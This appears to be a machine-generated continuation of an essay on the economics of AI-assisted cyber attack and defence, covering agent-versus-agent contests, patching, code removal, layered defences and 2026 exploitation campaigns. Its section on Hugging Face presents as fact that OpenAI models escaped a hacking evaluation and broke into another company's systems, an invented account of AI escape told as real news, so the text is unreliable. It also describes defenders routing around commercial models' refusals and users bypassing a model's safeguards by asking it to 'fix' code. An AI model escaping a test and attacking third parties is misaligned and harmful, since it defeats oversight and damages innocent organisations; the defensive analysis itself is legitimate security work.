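The prices are still encouraging for a poorer defender. Running Opus 4.8 on all 93 attempts cost $28.80, or about $10 for one pass through the investigation, not counting the log software or the analysts. The choice of model also made a large difference. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 scored 87.1% on the investigation and GLM-5.2 scored 68.2%. That gap is much larger than the improvement in DeepSeek V4 Flash's score when its budget was doubled.

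### Contests between attacking and defending agents

Neither of those benchmarks has an opponent that reacts. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents. The teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

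| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Patched one and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Also kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defence looks easier than attack when the defender doesn't have to keep its services running, but when it does, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With only 46 teams, the data are compatible with a lead of 22 points for attackers or 14 for defenders, so the contests do not show that the two sides are equal.

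The strictest measure also understates how well the defenders did. No attacker got into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of these counted as complete defences, because the defender also had to patch something and avoid interruptions. However, many machines stayed safe only because the attacking agent was not good enough.

Both sides had the same model and similar resources, so the contests do not show what happens when one side has ten times the compute. The matches were short, which gave attackers little time for long attacks. Defenders started with full control of their machines, while attackers had only a network address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

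Defending agents often caused interruptions by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login. A company that lets an agent respond to intrusions could limit it to actions that people can easily undo, such as suspending one account or disconnecting one machine.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13. The models took about 17,600 actions, or nearly 4,000 a day, most of which failed.

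According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company already used a language model to triage signals from its security software. Several signals together revealed the break-in. But according to the security company Anzenna, the system did not treat the alert as urgent or call the staff on duty. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that automatic defences had blocked many attempts over several days without anyone investigating.

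The intruder gained administrator rights within 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it. By then, faster log analysis would have come too late to stop the intruder from gaining those rights.

More compute would probably not have prevented this delay, since the software had already found the attack. OpenAI, which has far more compute than Hugging Face, also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that the company failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in.

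Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. Kaspersky recommends raising an alert's priority when the number of blocked attempts jumps, and practising for night and weekend attacks. These measures take staff time but very little compute.

Rob T. Lee co-wrote a study of the incident. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, he also recommends decoys such as fake passwords and servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so an alert from one is rarely false. If a tenth of the passwords an intruder finds are fake, an intruder who tries 20 at random has an 88% chance of using at least one fake.

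### Rebuilding the timeline

After stopping the attack, Hugging Face obtained the intruder's own logs and had AI agents go through them to find out what the intruder had done. The agents worked out the order of events, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from misleading activity. In a later account, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes grouping the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters and says doing the work by hand was impractical.

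Hugging Face says the agents did in hours what would usually take days. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody timed people doing the same work, so the time saved is an estimate. The compute was probably cheap. If the agents used 10,000 tokens per action, which is a guess, the analysis would have cost about $80 at $0.46 per million tokens, the price implied by AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2.

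Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The responders then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attack data, and the passwords in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

Kassianik and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary investigations cause fewer refusals than hacking challenges do. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges, but refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts at the investigation. Hugging Face's requests probably looked more like hacking.

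Getting approval from a model's provider beforehand might help defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though Kassianik and colleagues could not rule out other causes. But a defender with approval still depends on the provider during an emergency.

Even with the agents' help, the responders could not always tell what was dangerous. According to Lee, the intruder had left code from its test across the systems, and this code looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies rather than try to decide which pieces were harmless.

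## Defending without matching the attacker's compute

A defender without enough compute to search for vulnerabilities as long as the attacker can still share the work of searching with others, use advantages that only the system's owner has, remove risky code, put several barriers in the attacker's way, or keep less that is worth stealing. Most of these measures take more in staff time, lost features or inconvenience than in compute.

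### Sharing the search of common code

Companies run much of the same software, so when one finds and reports a bug, the fix protects everyone who installs it. Suppose an attacker spends $100,000 searching a library that 1,000 companies use. A company that spends $500 on its own search has r = 200. If all 1,000 companies put $500 into a joint search, they spend $500,000 and r falls to 0.2. If the bugs' difficulty is evenly spread and c = 10, as in the earlier example, the attacker's residual bugs fall from about 53 to about 2.

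The money should go into one planned search. A thousand separate $500 searches would mostly be too short to find the bugs that need long attempts, and maintainers would keep getting reports of the same easy ones.

Breunig argued that if the companies relying on a shared library spend tokens on securing it, the library will probably be safer than any code one company can afford to check alone. He was responding to programmers who, after several attacks through compromised libraries, proposed that AI agents rewrite the few functions a company needs so that it could stop using shared libraries. He conceded that a flaw in a popular library is also worth more to attackers.

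Vauda notes in *Failure got cheap*, an essay on the economics of AI attacks, that the exploit buyer Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a complete set of iPhone exploits. An attacker willing to spend that much against the companies' $500,000 would have r = 14 and about 27 residual bugs.

Even so, sharing the cost of the search stops the ratio from growing with the software's popularity. Suppose an attacker can make up to $1,000 from each user, and each user pays $500 towards the search. The potential loot and the defenders' budget both grow in proportion to the number of users, so an attacker who wants a profit has no reason to go beyond r = 2, whether the library has a thousand users or a million. If one company searches alone, the ratio gets worse with every new user.

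Users who pay nothing get the same fixes, which tempts everyone to let others pay. If only one company in ten contributes, the fund shrinks to $50,000, r rises to 2, and the attacker has about 11 residual bugs. The main shortage may be reviewers' time, though, rather than money for searching. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters scour its 40 million lines of code* reports that the maintainers call themselves "completely overwhelmed". A joint fund should probably pay for reviewers before more tokens.

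### What only the owner has

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* lists direct access to the code as one of the defender's structural advantages. This helps only with private code, since attackers can read open-source programs too. Someone attacking private software has to work from the compiled program or from a remote server's responses.

If this multiplies the compute needed to find each bug by k, the attacker's effective ratio is r/k. With r = 10 and k = 10, the attacker does no better than one with equal compute, and the residual in the example falls from 24 bugs to 7. k must vary a lot. It may be small for programs that attackers can download, since Mythos Preview built Windows exploits from compiled patches. It should be larger for software that never leaves the owner's servers, unless somebody steals the code. Murphy and Stone point out that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard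 has broken into private code repositories.

Owners can also build a copy of their system and attack it as hard as they like, while an outsider has to test attacks on the real one and risk setting off alarms. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need attacking agents for this, because they can't tell from a list of bugs which ones an attacker would use. The researchers propose confining such agents to audited test networks.

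OpenAI did something similar in a company-wide security sprint. Agents marked 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% on running copies of the company's services. After this check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. But the sprint took more than 250 people, and setting up the copies delayed testing. Findings that agents couldn't reproduce could still be real, since some tests failed only because a copy lacked the right software or settings.

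A small owner can start with much less. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes asking OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including settings that let strangers forge email from his address, and fixed them within an hour. Brockman helps run OpenAI, so he is advertising his own product, and he says many of the problems were probably harmless by themselves. But the model could fix them because it had access to his control panel, which an attacker would first have to break into.

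The owner's best advantage may be time, because it can fix bugs before release. Those bugs have no patch gap, and attackers can't learn about them from a published fix. Under the earlier budget, searching 10,000 changed lines a month costs about $500. However, Murphy and Stone note that most code in use was written long ago. Scanning before release doesn't help with that code, and the defender still misses any bugs its model can't find.

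### Removing and rewriting code

Searching harder lowers r, while removing buggy code lowers c, the number of new bugs that turn up each time the search budget grows 2.72-fold. The chance that the attacker has no residual bug at all is (1 + r)^(−c), which gives:

| c | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 95% |

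A defender at c = 1 and r = 100 has a 1% chance of leaving the attacker nothing to find. Matching the attacker's compute would raise that to 50%, but would take a hundred times the defender's present spending. Cutting c to 0.1 would raise it to 63% with no extra compute. However, that means removing nine-tenths of the findable bugs, and deleting half of a program whose bugs are evenly spread only halves c. The method therefore suits small programs with one job, such as a login service, far better than an operating system.

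Linux developers have begun deleting code partly because AI tools keep reporting bugs in it. In April 2026 they merged a change that removed 138,161 lines of old network code, according to Slashdot. According to *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports*, they dropped the amateur radio code because it had attracted bug reports for years and nobody had stepped up to help. It's FOSS's *Nobody Touched This Linux Driver for Years, Until AI Started Poking Around* describes a similar removal in August, of a driver for hardware discontinued in 2021.

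In November, vme_user, a driver for an industrial computer connection dating from 1981, was removed as well. Rudra (2026), in *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel Because AI Kept on Finding "Bugs" in it*, reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman deleted all 8,931 lines because nobody used them and language models kept looking for security flaws there. The public discussion doesn't show what the models had found. The removal took just over five weeks from proposal to merge and didn't require searching for bugs.

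These deletions remove less than 0.4% of the kernel, and most computers never ran the deleted code. They probably do more to reduce the maintainers' work than to protect users from attacks. A company can protect itself better by switching off features its own machines don't need, since it knows which features those are.

Removing code hurts anyone who still needs it. When someone proposed removing vme_user in June, Kroah-Hartman asked whether it really had no current users. Thorsten Leemhuis, who follows kernel development, says developers can restore a driver if real users appear, and have done so before. Others in the same discussion worried that owners of old hardware would notice only a year later, when the new kernel reached them, and would stay on an old, vulnerable one. Deleting code from new versions also leaves its bugs in every old version still in use.

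Code that has to stay can be written in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which Google uses for more and more of Android. Google (2025) reports that Android's Rust code has about a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the yearly number of such vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. This fall is firmer evidence than the thousandfold figure, which presumably rests on a handful of Rust bugs. The Rust code is also newer, so attackers have had less time to search it.

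Google's chart shows new memory-unsafe code and vulnerabilities falling together, which suggests that a defender can gain a lot by changing how it writes new code, without rewriting all its old code. Google also rolls back Rust changes about a quarter as often as changes to memory-unsafe code, so the safer language has not made development less reliable.

Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of bugs, such as a missing permission check. Google cites an industry norm in which memory errors make up 70% of vulnerabilities. If a rewrite removed every memory error and added no new bugs, c would fall from 1 to 0.3. With r = 100, the chance of leaving the attacker nothing would rise from 1% to 25%.

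Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always obeys a stated rule. If the proof is right, an attacker can't break that rule in that program, however much compute they have. Brockman expects AI models to make such proofs practical for software that was too complex for people to verify. The owner still has to state the right rules, because proving that a program never writes outside its memory doesn't prove that only authorized users can read a file.

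### Requiring several bugs at once

A defender can also arrange a system so that one bug isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Vauda treats an attack as a chain of steps and multiplies the chances of succeeding at each. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, the chance of getting past all three is 2.7%.

Layers help most when each is already fairly strong. Suppose an attacker needs a residual bug in each of three layers, and both sides divide their compute among them in the same way. The formula from the last table gives the attacker's chances:

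| c for each layer | r | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 13% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 99% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 21% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 37% | 5% |

Against an attacker with much more compute, three leaky layers are hardly better than one. Three small, carefully written layers cut the risk to 5%, from 37% with one such layer. This is another reason to reduce c before adding layers.

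In one Android case, a second layer of defense protected against a flaw in the first. Google found a memory bug in Android's Rust code before it reached a public release. The Hacker News reports that attackers could not have exploited the bug anyway, because Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, has its own protection against such errors.

According to Vauda, the models that broke into Hugging Face could move from a restricted part of one machine to full control of it only because two settings were wrong. An account had too much power to start new programs, and no rule checked what kind of program it started. Correcting either setting would have blocked the move. Afterwards the company made changes that Vauda calls boring and cheap: it replaced its passwords and keys, narrowed what each could open, and cut off an internal service that had been giving out credentials.

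The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, but they often don't. One administrator's password may open all of them, or the same AI model may have written the code for each and repeated the same mistake. Attackers also learn as they go. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the models read files at one stage that revealed the flaw they used at the next. Vauda therefore recommends measuring the chances by attacking one's own systems instead of guessing them.

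Vauda also argues that a step nobody can pass is a wall, which no number of attempts will overcome, and cites Kimi K3's failure to achieve code execution on ExploitBench as an example. But within weeks, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of its attempts on the same benchmark. A defender who relies on a barrier because the shared model can't pass it should retest that barrier whenever a better model comes out.

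### Making attacks unprofitable

A thief has no reason to spend $1,000 to steal $500. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express this as

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose a program has 1,000 users and an attacker can make $2 from each. If the exploit costs $1,280, the average cost of a privilege-escalation bug in OpenAI's Linux search, the attacker makes $720. If half the users update in time, the attacker instead loses $280. But if the exploit's cost falls to $128, the attack is profitable as long as at least 65 users remain vulnerable.

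Defences that only raise the attacker's costs weaken as AI gets cheaper. Defences that reduce the profit per victim hold up better. When Carlini and colleagues had a model take over a session on a banking website, it filled in a $500 transfer for about $3 in computing costs. The bank's real customers were safe from this attack because the bank requires a second confirmation before it pays anyone new. An attacker who can't get that confirmation earns nothing, however cheap the attack becomes.

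A defender can also limit r by keeping less that is worth stealing. If a company has $20,000 worth stealing and spends $5,000 searching its own private software, an attacker who wants a profit has to spend less than $20,000, which keeps r below 4. This works only for software that nobody else uses, because an attacker can spread the cost of finding a flaw in common software over many victims.

Companies can keep fewer old records, set low limits on transfers and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Backups alone protect less than they used to, because many ransomware gangs now threaten to publish what they steal. AI also makes stolen records more valuable. Carlini and colleagues used models to search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For $60 to $100, a model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool found.

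Small programs used to be safe because they had too few users to be worth an attacker's effort. Carlini and colleagues tested this with 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, flagged 54 possible vulnerabilities. People confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought this was still too expensive for criminals. But an attacker who made 10 cents per user from an extension with 900 users would recover that $90, not counting the work of checking and using the flaw. The researchers reported their findings to the developers, and only one replied.

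Zhuo and colleagues stress that an attacker can also profit even if nearly every attempt fails. If an attempt costs $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, and a success is worth $50,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in about 300 attempts. Few small companies can make themselves that hard to break into. This calculation leaves out the risk of arrest, but Murphy and Stone expect that risk to shrink because AI can hide the habits that investigators use to recognise a hacker.

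### Early access and open weights

Developers of closed models can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. Project Glasswing came with $100 million in usage credits, enough to search about 230 million lines of code at the price per line of OpenAI's kernel search. OpenAI's Daybreak gives approved defenders access to its specialised security models.

The head start is useful only if fixes reach users before attackers get a comparable model. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, which is long enough to search a browser for vulnerabilities and update most copies of it, but may not be long enough for factory equipment or home routers. Credits also don't pay maintainers to review patches. Zhuo and colleagues add that limits on access stop working once someone publishes the weights of a similar model, so these programmes can only give defenders more time.

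They also leave most defenders out. Even paying customers lost access to a new model in June 2026. Vauda recounts that three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. In practice Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer, and the government didn't lift the order until June 30. The apparent cause was that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards largely by asking it to read code and fix the flaws, as a defender would.

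A developer can't cut off defenders' access to an open-weight model they have already downloaded, and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model when closed models refused to help. But if a developer releases a model to everyone at once, attackers can start using it on the same day as defenders, and an attacker with more compute will finish the first search for vulnerabilities sooner.

Whether early access or open release helps more depends on whether the software is shared or private. When the maintainers of a browser or an operating system get a model early, their users benefit through updates. This doesn't help a hospital's own booking system, because only the hospital can search it for bugs, and the hospital needs a model it can get. A developer of open-weight models could help both by giving the maintainers of common software access some months before release. Z.ai's two-week delay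 for GLM-5.3 was too short for that. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, and the fix then still has to reach users.

### State-sized attackers and better private models

An attacker with a government's budget doesn't need a profit, and Carlini and colleagues leave such attackers out of their model. Vauda cites an estimate that Stuxnet, which was built for sabotage and earned its makers nothing, cost about $100 million to design. Some states do steal for money. Vauda mentions the $2.02 billion in stolen cryptocurrency attributed to North Korea in 2025, and sums that large justify nearly any amount of compute.

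An attacker with a better private model poses a different problem. If that model can find 30 bugs that the shared model never will, the attacker has up to 30 more residual bugs, however much the defender and its allies search with the shared model. antirez predicted that better models, and faster access to them, would matter more to security than computing power would.

| Measure | Huge budget, same model | Better private model |
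|---|---|---|
| Shared search | Helps if enough users pay | Misses what only the private model finds |
| Owner's scans | Help, especially before release | Miss the same bugs |
| Removing code | Works | Works |
| Memory-safe languages | Work against memory errors | Work against memory errors |
| Layers | Work if each is strong | May all fail |
| Low profit | Fails unless the attacker wants money | Fails unless the attacker wants money |

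Removing code and preventing whole classes of error are the most reliable defenses, because the defender doesn't have to find a bug before the attacker does. Layered defenses are less certain to work. Zero Energy's stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not OpenAI's next models. Brockman wants systems in which several independent controls must fail together before anything catastrophic happens, but a better model could make them fail together.

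### Organisations that are slow to change

Many organisations would be easy to break into even with r below 1, because they rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone call these trailing-edge organisations and cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.

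Large companies can also be breached through a known flaw they failed to patch. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it that May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's systems, and Equifax had done neither.

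Such organisations benefit most from measures that others carry out. If a supplier rewrites a component in Rust or scans its code before release, its customers benefit with their next update, and with a cloud service they don't have to install it themselves. AI tools that list a company's systems or monitor its network are harder to adopt, because every company's network is different and someone has to connect the tools to it. Removing unused software is also hard when nobody knows what the company runs.

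Murphy and Stone suggest that these organisations start by giving one senior person the authority to order security changes. After that, they suggest listing all systems, measuring how long patches take to reach every machine, considering a supplier's security record before buying, and using AI to review the organisation's own code. Most of this needs very little compute. Waiting until after an attack is risky because, if many companies are attacked at once, they will all compete to hire the same few specialists.

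Murphy and Stone also want governments to set minimum security standards and let people sue if a company ignores those standards and loses their data. They expect this to work mainly on large companies, which have lawyers to warn them. Small firms may not know the rule exists, so Murphy and Stone propose that governments subsidise or provide their security audits.

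## Judging from real attacks whether defence is keeping up

The formulas in earlier sections estimate how many bugs an attacker could use. Checking whether attackers are actually getting in more often requires counting attacks, which attackers do not report. Five indicators are worth watching.

| Indicator | How people measure it | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited | Vulnerabilities with evidence of an attack, divided by all those published | 1.3% of AI-found ones, first half of 2026 |
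| Time to first attack | Days from the CVE record to evidence of an attack | Median 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Exploited before a fix | Share of exploited vulnerabilities attacked on or before the day of publication | 23.4%, down from 28.9% in 2025 |
| Backlog | Reported bugs compared with released patches | 27 patches for 1,611 bugs by July 21, 2026 |
| Losses | Victims, money or records | 881 listed US ransomware victims, second quarter of 2026 |

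The last figure comes from the security company Rapid7 and the others from VulnCheck.

### The calm first half of 2026

The number of published vulnerabilities rose steeply in early 2026, and Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, asked in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* whether attacks had risen too. He identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks on 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities in the period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so AI-found vulnerabilities might still be somewhat more or less attractive to attackers than others.

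Project Glasswing had led to 126 CVE records, and attackers had used one of those vulnerabilities. The usual rate of exploitation would give one or two.

Garrity concluded that frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The technology site The Next Web quotes him as calling AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

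The timing weakens that conclusion. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Glasswing began in April and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so none ran for the whole half-year. Microsoft's monthly security update covered a record 206 vulnerabilities in June and 622 in July. Attackers also had weaker open-weight models during the half-year, since Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.3 until August.

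### How the indicators mislead

The share of vulnerabilities exploited can fall while attacks increase. If attackers exploit 100 of 10,000 published vulnerabilities one year and 200 of 30,000 the next, the share drops from 1% to 0.7%, although defenders face twice as many exploited vulnerabilities. AI is now adding to the number of published vulnerabilities quickly enough for this to matter. The share also counts every exploited vulnerability equally, whether attackers used it against one company or a thousand.

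The median time to first attack fell by a third, but attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, about as many as before. Most of the change must therefore come from vulnerabilities attacked later. The median is also a poor guide to how fast a company should patch. A company that installs every fix on day 79 patches before the median time to first attack, but is too late for nearly half of the 495 exploited vulnerabilities VulnCheck recorded in the half-year.

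The share attacked on or before the day of publication is the closest public measure of zero-day attacks, and it fell too. But early attacks count only once someone notices them, which can take months. The ransomware group Interlock exploited a flaw in Cisco's firewall-management software for 36 days before Cisco disclosed it, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, discovered this only by searching its records after the disclosure. VulnCheck's 23.4% is 116 of the 495 flaws, so the whole improvement since 2025 would disappear if investigators found that another 27 were attacked on or before the day of publication.

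The reported backlog of unpatched bugs depends heavily on who is counting. Garrity found 27 released patches for 1,611 AI-found bugs with a 90-day disclosure deadline, but Anthropic alone had counted 97 patches two months earlier, so they were evidently counting different things. A backlog also grows when defenders search harder, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are winning.

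Losses matter most, but they are hard to trace to a cause. Ransomware gangs usually name victims to pressure those who have not paid, so their lists leave out many who paid quickly. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also leave out the many break-ins that need no software flaw. Digital Watch's *AWS warns of AI powered cybercrime* describes one such case, in which a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries through exposed management ports and weak passwords.

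Published exploits are easy to find, but counting them can overstate the threat. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and attributed much of the growth to AI-written code, some of which does not work.

### The bugs attackers keep

Somebody reported each of Garrity's 1,061 vulnerabilities, but an attacker who finds a bug with AI has no reason to disclose the bug or the use of AI. The 14 that were exploited therefore mostly show how often attackers use bugs that defenders have published, and give little information about bugs that only attackers know.

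In the earlier example with evenly spread difficulty, the defender finds and fixes 50 bugs, while an attacker with ten times the compute has 24 others. If attackers exploit one of the 50 on machines that lack the fix, the share of fixed bugs exploited is 2%, whether the attacker has 24 other bugs or 240. Each of those other bugs enters the record only when somebody catches an attacker using it.

Ransomware gangs seem to rely heavily on vulnerabilities that first come to light because attackers are already using them. VulnCheck reports that this was true of 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs had working attacks that nobody else had published or sold.

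Defenders could estimate part of what they are missing by searching old records for earlier attacks whenever a serious new bug is found, as AWS did for Cisco's. If they did this for 200 bugs and found earlier attacks on 10, attackers were already exploiting at least 5% of them. That would also be a minimum for q, the chance that an attacker already has an exploit. Whether an embargo is worthwhile depends on q. The true value would be higher, because a careful attacker may never touch a machine that keeps such records.

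### PaperCut

The clearest sign that defences are under strain came at the end of August, when an attacker used AI agents to break into organisations running PaperCut, a print management program. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through sensors around the world, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

PaperCut published its warning about the flaws on August 27. Four days later, the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the warning along with the old and fixed versions of the program.

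| Time since that download | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in, at a target in Australia |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full control of that target's network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Mass attack begins, reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 18 hours 45 minutes | 78 organisations |
| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in |

By the end the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the installations belonged to schools, universities and other educational institutions, probably because these are PaperCut's main customers.

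The attacker used OpenAI's Codex software to manage hundreds of agents running on a model from DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights. GreyNoise does not report the cost or the model's version. At the price AISI paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro, even 100 million tokens for each installation would have cost about $520 in total.

No victim needed to match that spending. The fixed version was available before the attacker started work, and installing it by that Monday afternoon would have protected an organisation from these flaws. The attacker succeeded by acting sooner than the victims. VulnCheck's indicator would record four days from disclosure to attack, but the work took only four hours. If the attacker had started on August 27, hardly anyone would have installed the fix in time.

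Compute did help the attacker reach more victims. A single agent working through the same list would have taken much longer, and some organisations would have patched before it reached them.

The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the organisations. GreyNoise takes this as evidence that ordinary hardening still works, and reports that a Cloudflare filter defeated at least one attack. But the attacker did not follow up on every break-in, so the other 383 organisations did not necessarily defend themselves well. Gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass access to others, so any losses may show up much later.

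### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites by one estimate quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Together they can let a stranger run programs on a web server. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew about the problem long before the public did. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that an audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model in August 2026 to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. If so, the maintainers had lacked a good judgment of how severe the problem was, and judging severity is also the task models have done worst at.

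The maintainers kept the flaws under embargo until October 21. Amazon runs honeypots, which are decoy servers that attract attackers. CJ Moses, a security chief there, reports that somebody tried to exploit PHP2Shell on one of them on October 17. More attempts followed in the early hours of October 21, probably from several attackers. Moses could not say how the first attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real server.

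It is therefore unclear how much compute mattered. Details leaked before the release, and an attacker who had those details early needed little compute to find the flaws. But an attacker could also have found the flaws independently, since an AI-assisted audit had recently shown how dangerous they were. In that case the embargo gave the attacker more time, and a larger compute budget may have helped.

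Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, then saw attempts rise from thousands in the ten hours before the announcement to millions by that night. Yet on October 22 the security company Defiant had confirmed no break-ins among the more than 5 million WordPress sites it protects. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successful attacks on honeypots by October 26, but the researcher who recorded them had chosen a configuration that made success easier. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, adds that GreyNoise had seen six successful attacks by October 29. A defender who judged the danger by the number of attempts would have overestimated it by a factor of thousands.

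The PHP2Shell flaws may give richer attackers a real advantage. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said that the whole industry had been "throwing their token budgets" at the flaws for nearly a week, and that reliable, indiscriminate attacks had still not appeared. Trail of Bits, another security firm, said it had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers, but did not publish it. When a working exploit is this hard to build, attackers who can pay for more attempts or better engineers may have one well before poorer attackers do. Website owners could still stop the attack by installing the fix, which doesn't require AI.

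The most serious known campaign was narrow. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an apparently Chinese attacker who found 19,000 firewalls online. Greig reports that the attacker cut this list to 240 targets and got into 24 of them, one fewer than Dream's count. The attacker adapted the exploit to particular versions of the firewall's software and combined it with a flaw in Linux. On most of the firewalls it breached, the attacker only left a way to return. It gave more attention to a few, which belonged to a network affiliated with the US government.

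Dream, a security company, found AI tools on the attacker's machines, including Claude Code and a hacking platform set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The campaign clearly took preparation and skill, but outsiders don't know how much compute it used.

Most of these break-ins happened on October 23 and 24, two or three days after PHP's maintainers released their fixes. But the firewalls ran an older version of PHP than any those fixes covered, so their owners depended on the manufacturer for an official update, which more compute would not have given them. They could have protected themselves by keeping the firewall's management page off the internet.

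### October's disclosures and November's warning

PHP2Shell was part of a wave of critical disclosures, including flaws in the programming platform GitLab, that people began calling Black October. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign. They usually mean that someone found a bug and reported it, which is what a defender wants. Lambert therefore sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. But a wave of disclosures also gives attackers many hints at once and leaves everyone else with more to patch. The disclosures contain no evidence that attackers had outspent anyone.

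October's losses are just as hard to interpret. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert warns against concluding much from this, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

Better evidence that attackers were adopting AI agents came in November. From October 3 to November 5, Amazon's honeypots captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source program that lets AI models carry out test attacks. The requests included the agents' working memory from real criminal campaigns. According to the security company Arete, the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on November 13. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host the program, but some may belong to legitimate testers, and the number does not measure how many attacks succeeded.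 Both criminals and state-backed groups use ARTEX. Its developer has taken down the original, but copies remain available.

### Lambert's reconsideration

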